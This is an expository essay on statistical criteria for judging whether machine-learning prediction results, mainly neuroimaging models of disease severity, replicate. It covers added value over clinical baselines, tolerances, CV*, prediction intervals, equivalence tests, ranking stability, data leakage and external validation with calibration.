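Baseline severity alone could produce a high R², because people who are very ill this year are usually still very ill next year. If the correlation between severity scores in the two years were 0.75, a linear model using only the baseline score would have an R² of about 0.56, practically the same as the 0.558 that Nguyen and colleagues reported for fALFF at Year 1. Adding an uninformative scan would not change the R² much, and the combined model would still beat chance easily.

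The baseline targets are more informative about the scans because the severity score is the outcome there and cannot be an input. For these targets, scores from the nested choice were near or below zero.

The Year 1 and Year 2 results still have some value, because Nguyen and colleagues set out to predict severity from clinical and imaging measures together, and that combined prediction worked again. But the repeat gives little support to the more interesting claim that doctors can learn something about a patient's future from functional MRI that they could not learn from an ordinary examination.

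### Testing what the scans add

To test that claim, researchers need a reference model trained on the clinical variables alone. They train a second model on the same variables plus the scans, then score both on the same left-out patients. The difference in scores estimates how much the scans improve prediction.

An ordinary shuffle can't test this difference, because it would also break the link between the clinical variables and the outcome. *Sequential double cross-validation for assessment of added predictive ability* (2016) presents a two-stage alternative. The first stage predicts the outcome from the established variables, and the second uses the new features to predict the first stage's errors. To estimate how well the new features would perform by chance, researchers create artificial outcomes that only the established variables can predict, then repeat both stages.

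Suppose the clinical variables predict scores of 40 and 30 for two patients whose true scores are 46 and 27. Swapping the errors, +6 and −3, gives artificial scores of 37 and 36. Shuffling the errors across a whole cohort preserves the link between the scores and the clinical variables but breaks any link between the errors and the scans. If adding the scans improves predictions of the real scores more than predictions of nearly all the artificial sets, the scans probably add information.

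Researchers sometimes compare the two models over many random splits into training and test patients instead. The splits share most of their patients, so they are not separate experiments. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 50 splits, in which one method beats another by 0.025 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.040. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.00006. A standard correction for the overlap, due to Nadeau and Bengio, calculates the standard error as

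0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.0145

where 1/9 is the size of the test set relative to the training set. This is more than twice the ordinary standard error, and p rises to 0.09. An advantage that had looked almost certain could easily be luck.

### Can a stricter reference rescue the criterion?

Someone who thinks beating chance is enough can accept all this and replace chance with the reference model. The repeat then succeeds if the scans again improve on the clinical variables. This keeps the main advantage of the original criterion, since both models are tested on the same patients and nobody has to compare scores across cohorts. It is also a much better test of an imaging claim.

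The value of comparing a model with a reference model depends on how good the reference is. A reference that uses only age and sex is easy to beat, while one that includes baseline severity is much harder. The reference also needs as much tuning as the model it is compared with, or an improvement due to extra tuning may be attributed to the scans. If the original study never reported such a comparison, a repeat study that makes one is testing a stronger claim, and failing that test would not contradict the original result.

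Under either standard, a small cohort can easily miss a real effect. With 22 test patients in each group, a single AUC must reach about 0.645 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so a model whose true AUC is 0.645 would fail about half the time. In Alve's simulations, the permutation test detected a real effect of moderate size in 25% of cohorts of 20 people and in 92.5% of cohorts of 80. Alve therefore warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no link. The added value of scans is usually smaller than the full advantage over chance, so a small repeat study is even more likely to miss it.

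In very large cohorts, the criterion becomes too easy to meet. With 10,000 test patients in each group, the standard error of a chance AUC is 0.004, so an AUC of 0.51 is clearly better than chance. By this standard, it would replicate the AUC of 0.795 that Shu and colleagues reported for white matter. It would confirm that white matter texture carries some information about progression, but a doctor using it to predict which patients will get worse would do hardly better than chance.

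## The view that the score must be about the same

On this view, a repeat succeeds only if its score is close to the original one, even if it beats chance again, because how people act on a prediction depends on how good it is.

Suppose severity scores in a clinic have a standard deviation of 16 points, so predicting the average for every patient is typically off by 16. A model with an R² of 0.30 cuts the typical error to 16 × √0.70 = 13.4 points. A model with an R² of 0.05 cuts it only to 15.6, an improvement few doctors would notice. The difference also matters to people planning a drug trial, because if they adjust the results for a prediction of each patient's outcome, they need only about 1 − R² times as many patients. Planners who trusted the R² of 0.30 would recruit 70 patients instead of 100, which would be too few if the true value were 0.05, because they would then need 95.

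Researchers often disagree about how close the new score must be to the original. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) describes four teams that repeated the same study of automatic essay grading. All four reported similarly large deviations from the original scores, but only one concluded that its repeat had failed.

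### A fixed tolerance

The simplest rule sets a tolerance δ in advance. If a is the original score and b the repeated one, they agree when

|b − a| ≤ δ

Germani and colleagues set δ at 0.15 for R² because a larger drop could bring the lowest original score, 0.152, down to chance. They add that the original authors had considered even this score good enough to count as a prediction.

The argument works only for the lowest score. If the original score is 0.152, the rule accepts anything from just above zero to 0.302, so an almost useless model passes. The rule also rejects an R² of 0.40 when the original is 0.558, even though 0.40 is well above chance. It would be better to base the tolerance on what people will do with the model. The trial planners, for example, could work out how far R² can fall before their trial becomes too small.

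### Relative error

Another rule divides the difference by the original score:

|b − a| / |a|

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) counts a number as reproduced if the relative error is at most 5% and as close if it is at most 10%. Its benchmark, SEER-Repro, contains 20 published studies based on a large US cancer registry. The researchers split the findings into 2,190 small claims, such as a mean age at diagnosis of 63 years, and had an AI agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write and run code to check each one. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on 3.5% and failed on 19.2%. The share reproduced ranged from 53% to over 99% across the papers.

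| Cause of failure | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or changed since the study | 251 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 48 |
| Analysis not described precisely enough | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Suspected mistakes in extracting or grading the claim | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

The exact tolerance hardly mattered here, since doubling it from 5% to 10% let only 76 more claims pass. In 212 of the 420 failures, the agent lacked the necessary data. However, these claims are mostly counts, rates and averages, which suit a percentage rule better than prediction scores do.

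Relative error depends on where the scale has its zero, which for prediction scores is partly a matter of convention. None of the eight best-of-12 results of Germani and colleagues is within 10% of the original when measured by R², but when the same predictions, from the same models and patients, are measured by RMSE, one is within 5% and three more are within 10%. A small R² also makes the rule very strict, because 5% of 0.152 is less than 0.01.

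### The coefficient of variation

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, prefers to measure the degree of agreement without a pass mark. She borrows her definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, in which reproducibility is how closely repeated measurements agree under stated conditions. For n scores with mean m,

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

where s* is the standard deviation, corrected for bias in small samples. CV* is therefore the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average.

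One of Belz's examples is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave between 87.2 and 92 grams, for a CV* of 2.6. Most of the difference probably came from a cleaning in 1991, which removed dirt and corrosion. Another example is the essay-grading system that the four teams tested. Its eight scores, including the original, ranged from 0.680 to 0.732 and had a CV* of 3.8, which Belz considers high for this kind of score. She recommends first measuring the variation when nothing changes, then changing something on purpose and measuring again. The increase in CV* estimates the effect of the change.

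That procedure is the best part of the framework, but most medical prediction studies have only one repeat. With two scores, the formula reduces to

CV* = 99.7 × |b − a| / |m|

which is practically the relative error again, with the average of the two scores in place of the original. Belz herself advises having at least three scores. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, nevertheless calculate it for pairs. They reran text generators with the original code and got average values of 1.2 and 1.4, while repeats of evaluations by human judges rarely get below 5.

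CV* also depends on where zero falls on the scale. In one of Belz's examples, ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 give a CV* of 11.0, but the same ratings shifted to a scale from 0 to 6 give 13.2. She therefore recommends starting rating scales at zero. That can't be done with R², which has no lowest value, and its average can be close to zero. When Germani and colleagues retrained the original combination for ReHo at Year 4, R² went from 0.255 to −0.230, which gives a CV* of about 3,900.

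Someone must still decide how much variation is acceptable. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) report CV* for methods that tell people how to reverse an automated decision, but separately judge whether each method's main claims hold up.

### Prediction intervals

Two studies of the same effect will differ by luck, because each has a limited sample. A prediction interval is the range in which the second result should fall 95% of the time if luck is the only difference. Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, calculate it for a correlation r. They convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), find

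z ± 1.96 × √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes, and convert the ends back into correlations.

Suppose predictions correlate at 0.55 with the true scores of 82 patients, an R² of about 0.30. In a repeat with 82 new patients, the correlation should fall between 0.30 and 0.73, an R² between 0.09 and 0.53. A repeat with an R² of 0.12 would therefore pass, but it would fail if its R² had to be within 0.15 of the original.

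Leek and colleagues applied the method to a project that had repeated 100 psychology experiments. Newspapers had reported that only 36% replicated, meaning that the original and repeated experiments both had statistically significant results. But of the 92 effects that could be compared, 70 were inside the prediction interval and two were above it.

The published version of *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016) warns that a repeat can pass without revealing much about the true effect, because imprecise original results produce wide intervals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, which found 56 of 97 positive effects consistent with their intervals, notes the irony that a more uncertain original result is harder to contradict. For example, an R² of 0.255 from 33 patients, repeated with 30 others, has an interval from almost zero to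 0.63, so a nearly useless model could pass.

Prediction intervals have a practical advantage because researchers can calculate them before the repeat begins, so nobody can adjust the criterion afterwards (Spence and Stanley, 2016, *Prediction Interval*). If the interval includes nearly every plausible score, researchers know in advance that the repeat will provide little evidence either way. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* argues that if a large, well-designed repeat produces a score outside the interval, researchers should take that seriously instead of attributing it to sampling error.

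If both studies use the same people, the samples are not independent and these formulas do not apply. The relevant variation is then between runs of the same code. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of how well AI agents reproduce published computations, estimates this variation by running the original code three times. Suppose the runs give 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 95% interval for another run is 0.68 ± 4.30 × 0.01 × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.63 to 0.73. A published score of 0.74 would be slightly too high to come from the same code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a follow-up to *CORE-Bench*, grades each result as a match after rounding, a score within the interval, or a failure.

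### Equivalence tests

With a prediction interval, researchers assume agreement until the data contradict it. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. They choose a tolerance δ, calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference,

(b − a) ± 1.645 × standard error of the difference

and declare the scores equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for a difference that is too low and one for a difference that is too high.

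Suppose a second AUC is 0.02 lower than the first and the standard error of the difference is 0.035. The interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.04, which shows equivalence with a tolerance of 0.10 but not 0.05. With this standard error, even identical scores would fail at 0.05, because the interval would extend 0.058 on either side of zero. A small repeat is therefore very unlikely to pass an equivalence test, even though it will nearly always meet the prediction-interval criterion.

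### One pair of scores, several verdicts

Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model to predict from a psychology paper's text whether its findings would replicate. Using 388 papers with known replication results, they reported an AUC of 0.74. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model in another programming language, used the same 388 papers and got an AUC of 0.68. They called this a partial success.

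| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 0.10 | Difference of 0.06 | Agreement |
| Fixed tolerance of 0.05 | Difference of 0.06 | No agreement |
| Relative error | 0.06/0.74 = 8% | Close |
| Relative error in the gain over chance | 0.06/0.24 = 25% | Not reproduced |
| CV* | 8.4 | No pass mark |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.67 to 0.81 | Agreement |
| Equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.10 | Difference between −0.12 and 0.00 | Agreement not shown |

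The prediction interval and the equivalence test assume that half of the papers had replicated, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.025. They also wrongly treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of papers. Papers that are hard for one version of the model are probably hard for the other, which cancels much of the sampling error in the difference between the scores. If the correlation between the two scores' sampling errors is above about 0.25, a fall of 0.06 is outside the prediction interval. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would narrow the interval to between 0.71 and 0.77, which excludes the repeated score of 0.68. The likely cause would then be something in the code or settings.

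Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers and three papers with contradictory labels. They removed all 40, changed the text features and tuned the model again, and the AUC rose to 0.76. This is within 3% of the original score, closer than the faithful workflow came. Duplicates can inflate a score if copies of a paper end up in both the training and test sets, but because several things changed at once, the result doesn't show how much the duplicates mattered here.

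### Why repeats should score lower

A published score depends partly on luck, and researchers are more likely to publish when they are lucky. Suppose many teams study models with a true AUC of 0.70, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.04. If only teams that score at least 0.74 publish, their average published AUC is 0.76. When others repeat these studies and report every result, the average falls to 0.70, although nobody has made a mistake.

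*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) makes the same point about significant results, some of which come from lucky samples when the effect is small or nonexistent. The psychology experiments also fit this pattern, because 20 of the 92 repeated effects were below their intervals. If the results had differed only by chance, about two should have been below and about two above.

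Prediction scores tend to fall too, though not always by much. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) reported a cross-validated AUC of 0.77 for a model with much the same purpose as Youyou's. In a preregistered test on new studies, its AUC was 0.73. Belz and colleagues compared 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from language research, where the repeats were meant to keep everything the same. Only 77 pairs were identical, and the repeat was worse in 59% of the other 436. They find this puzzling when conditions are the same, but suggest that selection of better results could explain such a fall when conditions change.

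A repeat study can also reproduce part of the original study's selection of results. Nguyen and colleagues and Germani and colleagues both reported the best of 12 combinations, so there was less reason to expect the score to fall. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about how well the models would predict for new patients.

One could allow for the fall by lowering the original score before comparing the two. This is reasonable for judging whether the second team found the same underlying relationship. But if a doctor or trial planner relied on the published score, that score was still too high, even if the fall was predictable. Some statisticians therefore use measures that penalise a repeat whose effect is smaller than the original, such as the sceptical p-value described in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026).

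### When the repeat scores much higher

A rule based on the absolute difference counts a much better score as a failure to replicate. Germani and colleagues' fALFF result at Year 4 rose from 0.152 to 0.411, well outside their tolerance. Leek and colleagues, by contrast, counted the two psychology effects that fell above their intervals as replicated.

A higher score supports the claim that a model predicts at least as well as reported. But it is also a reason to check the work, since data leakage, an easier group of patients or a lucky choice among many models could raise the score. The higher score at Year 4 looks more like instability than an improvement, because there were only 30 patients, and the advantage shrank with the nested choice and vanished with the original combination. The partial reproduction also scored higher at Year 4, so the rebuilt image processing cannot be the whole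 explanation. Updates to the clinical data may have contributed.

### Differences that are not luck

The main objection to a fixed tolerance is that it does not account for sampling error or case mix (the distribution of age, severity and other relevant traits in a cohort). The same tolerance of 0.15 applies whether there are 30 patients or 3,000, and whether the second clinic treats similar people or much sicker ones.

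Prediction intervals and equivalence tests account for the number of patients but not for case mix, because their formulas assume that both studies sample from the same population. Spence and Stanley state that their intervals cover only sampling error. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* likewise describes the prediction interval as a check of whether two estimates are statistically consistent. If they are not, the original score may have been wrong, or the patients may differ. R², for instance, depends on how widely severity varies in the cohort. This problem is more visible in larger studies, because their intervals are so narrow that a modest difference in age or severity can put a sound result outside them.

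Statisticians can widen the interval to include real differences between studies. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* recommends this when forecasting a new result from several earlier ones. If the true AUC varied between populations with a standard deviation of 0.03, the interval around 0.74 would grow from 0.67–0.81 to 0.63–0.85 for two independent studies of the same size. But a single original study gives no estimate of that variation, so researchers with only one original and one repeat have to take that standard deviation from similar models or guess it.

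## The view that the order of the models must hold

Many prediction papers compare models to show that a new method beats an older one, or that scans improve on clinical data alone. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference and found that over 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods. The natural way to test such a claim is to check whether the same model performs better again in a new study.

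The order of the models can also hold when their scores change. Researchers test rival models on the same patients, so a cohort whose patients are harder to tell apart affects every model. Each model's AUC may fall by 0.10, for example. Under a tolerance of 0.05, every result would then count as a failure, even though a doctor choosing between the models should still make the same choice.

### Comparing whole rankings

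Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. If P pairs are in the same order in both studies and Q pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. This invented example has four models and therefore six pairs.

| Model | Original AUC | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
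| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

In the first repeat, only B and C swap places, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In the second, only A and B swap, and τ is again 0.67, although the top-ranked model has changed. A high τ is also weak evidence with so few models, since 4 of the 24 possible orders (17%) give at least 0.67.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how consistently professional translators rank translation software. They found that τ depended mostly on pairs so unequal that almost any study would order them correctly. Their alternative considers only the differences that a study found to be statistically significant. For two studies e₁ and e₂,

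SR(e₁, e₂) = 1 if every significant difference in e₁ has the same direction in e₂, and 0 otherwise

The stable ranking probability is the average of SR over all ordered pairs of studies. Suppose one study finds A significantly better than C and D, a second finds only A significantly better than D, and a third finds only C significantly better than D. All three rank D last, but only the third puts C above A. Five of the six ordered pairs pass. The first study followed by the third fails because the third reverses the first's significant result for A over C. The probability is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

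With one original study and one repeat, the result is either yes or no. The measure sensibly ignores near ties, but an original study too small to find any significant difference between the models automatically counts as replicated, because a repeat has nothing to contradict.

### Measuring the advantage over a reference model

A ranking does not show how far ahead the winner is. Breuer, Ferro and colleagues (2020), in *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments*, use two measures of this for search engines. Write a for the new model's score, b for the reference model's score, and a′ and b′ for their scores in the repeat. The effect ratio and the change in relative improvement are

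ER = (a′ − b′) / (a − b)

ΔRI = (a − b)/b − (a′ − b′)/b′

An effect ratio of 1 means the advantage is as large as before. A ratio of zero or below means the new model no longer does better, which Breuer and colleagues call a complete failure. A positive ΔRI means the percentage improvement has shrunk. The table shows three possible repeats of a study that reported an R² of 0.30 with scans and 0.20 without them.

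| R² with scans | R² without scans | ER | ΔRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.0 | −0.17 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first row, both scores have halved, so the absolute advantage is half as large but the relative improvement is still 50%. ΔRI needs a reference score well above zero, since a rise in R² from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% improvement. The effect ratio is therefore safer for R².

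Breuer and colleagues rebuilt two systems that rank newspaper articles by relevance, one of them trained on more data. They tested 20 versions of each, some deliberately poor, on articles from a different newspaper. The weaker system's average precision fell from 0.37 to below 0.20 in every version, and its scores differed significantly from the original ones in all 20 t-tests. But the system with more training data still scored higher in all 20 versions on each of three measures. Its advantage ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 times the original one, so the direction of the advantage was replicated much better than its size.

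### Where the order held

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for years to rank models. They followed the original procedures for gathering and labelling images as closely as they could, then tested existing models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' order hardly changed.

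| Original rank | Original accuracy | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 3 |
| 4 | 82.5% | 72.2% | 1 |
| 21 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 |
| 43 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 44 |
| 64 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 |

A straight line predicts the new accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For the model in 21st place, this gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%. The slope was 1.69 on CIFAR-10, and a slope above 1 means that better models lost less accuracy. If years of tuning to the old test images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new images.

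The top model changed on ImageNet, but the old and new top models both scored 72.2%, and each accuracy is uncertain by almost a percentage point. Requiring the same top model would have excluded one of the clearest examples of a stable ranking.

In medicine, researchers usually retrain the models. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, also retrained important image models, using a dataset designed to be very different from ImageNet, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews several such alternatives to ImageNet and finds large drops in accuracy but stable rankings.

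More recent results with text are mixed. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models on how well they classify texts by subject, and reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between two real collections. It also compares these rankings with those from an artificial collection. The criterion, fixed before most of the tests, was a correlation of at least 0.6 with a confidence interval entirely above zero, and all four versions of the task met it.

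Rankings of language models are less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found contradictory rankings even among benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. When they gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Much of the disagreement apparently came from differences in how well the models were prepared for each test.

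### Where the order reversed

A harder test may lower every score by a similar amount, but data leakage can raise some models' scores much more than others'. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reanalysed studies that predict civil war from features such as a country's GDP. Of the 12 suitable papers with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression, a standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in only those four.

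In a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing. The researchers filled the gaps using the training and test data together, including the outcomes, so the filled-in values differed between cases of war and peace. A random forest could learn that peace went with a narrow range of values, but logistic regression could not, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a feature increases.

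Kapoor and Narayanan reran the study, then filled in the missing values using only the training data. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the AUCs.

| Model | Published | Rerun with leakage | Leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
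| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The rerun with leakage ranks the models in the same order as the published result (τ = 1), so it would pass any test based on order, but only because it repeats the error. Removing the leakage lowers τ to 0.33 and turns the random forest's 0.13 lead over the Hegre and Sambanis model into a 0.04 deficit, an effect ratio of −0.3.

Two later studies reused Muchlinski's filled-in data. In one, random forests had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.89, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. After correction, the random forests had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73, and logistic regression had 0.79. In the other, correction reduced the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01. The fourth study included features that partly gave away the outcome. Without them, its best complex models were 97.4% accurate, while predicting that each year's outcome would match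 the previous year's was 97.5% accurate. The study had compared its models with a much weaker baseline, which always predicted peace and was 86.1% accurate.

These corrections show that the claimed advantage had no sound support, but not that logistic regression is better, particularly in the Muchlinski case, where the test set contained so little real data. Because they reuse the original data, they also provide little evidence about how often a valid ranking would change in a new cohort.

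### Near ties in small cohorts

The ImageNet models' original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new test images. Clinical models are often almost equally accurate, and the cohorts are far smaller. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues trained five kinds of model to distinguish 222 Alzheimer's patients from 222 healthy people using brain measurements. The models' average accuracies were all between 78% and 80%.

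In classification papers, Christodoulou and colleagues found a median difference in accuracy of 0.01 between the top two methods and a median test set of 500 images. Such a small lead is weak evidence that the top method is better, as a rough calculation shows. If exactly one of two models is right on a share d of m test cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d/m). The table assumes that d is 10% and that the two models were equally likely to be better before the test.

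| Test cases | Standard error | Chance that a model leading by 0.01 is not better |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.048 | 42% |
| 500 | 0.014 | 24% |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 2% |

Christodoulou and colleagues used a more detailed calculation and also concluded that establishing a lead of 0.01 takes at least eight times the usual 500 images. They estimated that the claim to have a better model had more than a 5% chance of being false in 86% of classification papers, and more than a 30% chance in 58%. Only 13% of these papers had used a significance test.

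A model with a clear lead can reliably rank first even when the order of the models below it is uncertain. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tests language models with 899 questions. The top model stayed first in 94% of random half-sized versions of the test, but the test could not reliably separate models less than about two points apart.

Trying several models and settings makes the winner even less stable. If 12 combinations are equally good, the same one will win in two independent cohorts only one time in 12, so it is unsurprising that Germani and colleagues matched the original winner for only three of eight targets. Unequal tuning can also make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose chance typically shifts a score by 0.03, and researchers report the best of ten equally good, independent settings for their own method but try only one for the other. Their method will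 lead by about 0.046 on average, over four times the median difference that Christodoulou and colleagues found.

Two small studies can also rank the models differently because both are noisy. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 datasets, notes that a ranking from a limited sample is closer to the true ranking than to a ranking from another sample of the same size. When τ between an original study and its repeat is low, each study's ranking is therefore probably closer to the true one than τ suggests.

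### Testing the difference between two models

Researchers often compare two models with a t-test on their cross-validation scores, but this test has the same overlap problem as a t-test on repeated random splits. Repeating the cross-validation with new random divisions produces more scores without adding any patients.

Jafrasteh and colleagues showed the problem with two variants of the same logistic regression. They added random numbers to the model's coefficients for one variant and subtracted the same numbers for the other, so neither had a built-in advantage. On scans from 1,000 children, running the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant differences by 49 percentage points on average. Nadeau and Bengio's correction made the test more conservative, but the result still depended on the number of folds and repetitions.

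Not all of these findings are false alarms, since one variant may suit the task slightly better. But reshuffling the same patients should not make the evidence look so much stronger.

McNemar's test avoids some of this by using one prediction per patient from each model. If only the new model is right for u patients, and only the reference is right for v patients, the statistic is

(u − v)² / (u + v)

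Suppose that among 100 patients, u is 12 and v is 6. The new model's accuracy is six points higher, but the statistic is only 36/18 = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.16. DeLong's test similarly compares AUCs. In the experiments by Jafrasteh and colleagues, the results of both tests depended less on the number of folds than those of the t-tests did.

Whether two models differ significantly still depends on the test. When Jafrasteh and colleagues compared their five kinds of model on three datasets, using 25 cross-validation designs, McNemar's test found a significant difference 44% of the time and DeLong's 30%. Researchers who try several tests and designs can therefore often find a combination that favours their model. Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend using one of these two tests consistently, or requiring a worthwhile gain, such as five points of accuracy. Neither test works for R², so studies that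 predict severity scores need a different one.

### When a changed winner refutes the claim

Suppose a new model originally had an AUC of 0.80 against the reference model's 0.76, but in a repeat with different patients it has 0.69 against 0.71. Its lead has gone from 0.04 to −0.02. If each lead has a standard error of 0.04, the change of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.04 × √2 = 0.057, so it could easily be noise. The original lead was only one standard error above zero, so the original study gave only weak evidence that the new model was better.

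If each standard error is instead 0.01, the change is more than four times its standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the lead in the second cohort runs from −0.04 to just below zero, which is good evidence that the new model is worse there. That refutes a claim that it is better in general.

A claim can fail without the order reversing. If the confidence interval for the new lead runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the repeat doesn't show which model is better, but it does rule out an advantage of 0.04 in that cohort.

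A reversal is harder to interpret if the second cohort is much smaller and the researchers retrained the models. Complex models often need more training data than simple ones, so a complex new model might still be better in a cohort as large as the original. An unchanged order can also mean little. If the AUCs of three models fall from 0.80, 0.76 and 0.70 to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, the order is the same, but none of the models is now much use to a doctor.

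## The view that the original model must work unchanged on new patients

Retrained models can meet all of the criteria discussed so far. Many researchers who build prediction models for clinics also want the original model to predict well for new patients without any changes. A doctor can't retrain a model on a patient whose outcome isn't known yet, and can only enter that patient's features into a finished model. On this view, a study that retrains the model tests the training procedure but not the model that clinics would use.

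Retraining can also hide a change in the finding itself. When Germani and colleagues retrained the Parkinson's models, the brain regions that contributed most to the predictions mostly differed from those in the original study. With ReHo at baseline, none of the important scan features matched. Some of this difference may be harmless, since the best-performing model types also differed and related regions can substitute for each other. But a frozen model uses the same regions in new patients, so if it succeeds, the published pattern itself is predictive.

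Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) note in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* that psychiatric researchers build many models but rarely test them in other clinical settings.

### How an external validation works

An external validation tests a frozen model on people from outside the original study.

1. **Obtain the model.** For a regression, this means the intercept and every coefficient. For a random forest, it means the saved file. Researchers also need any constants that came from the original cohort, such as the averages and standard deviations for standardising features. If the original team used cross-validation, it must also fit a final model to everybody before there is anything to share.
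2. **Compute the same features.** The brain atlas, units, coding and time of measurement must all match. Standardising with the new cohort's own average would erase any real difference between the two groups of patients.
3. **Predict for every new patient** without using the outcomes.
4. **Measure ranking**, usually with the AUC.
5. **Measure calibration**, which is how well the predicted values match the observed ones on average.

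For a predicted risk p̂ and an actual risk p, researchers can measure calibration by fitting

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

For a severity score, the equation is y = α + βŷ. Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. If β is 1 but α is negative, every prediction is too high. If β is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting.

In this invented example, a model sorts 400 patients at each of two hospitals into four equal groups by their risk of getting worse within a year.

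| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Got worse, original hospital | Got worse, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 27 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| **All** | **400** | **200** | **97** |

The AUC is 0.75 at both hospitals, but the model predicts that 200 patients will get worse at the new hospital and only 97 do. In every group, the odds of getting worse are about a quarter of the predicted odds, so α is about −ln 4 = −1.39 and β is about 1. Suppose doctors give a demanding treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. At the original hospital, 140 of the 200 treated patients would have got worse without it. At the new hospital, only 77 would have, a difference that the AUC does not show.

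### Similar patients and different patients

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies...*, say that such a test can show a model's reproducibility or its transportability. A model is reproducible if it works on new patients who resemble the original ones, and transportable if it works on patients who differ, for example in age, severity or type of hospital. "Reproducibility" here has yet another meaning, since it requires new patients and no retraining.

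How to interpret a bad result depends on how similar the new patients are to the original ones. If the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.60 among very similar patients, and the cohort is large enough to rule out chance, the original score was probably too high. The same fall among much older patients may only mean that a sound model works less well for that age group. Debray and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much the two cohorts differ before interpreting the score.

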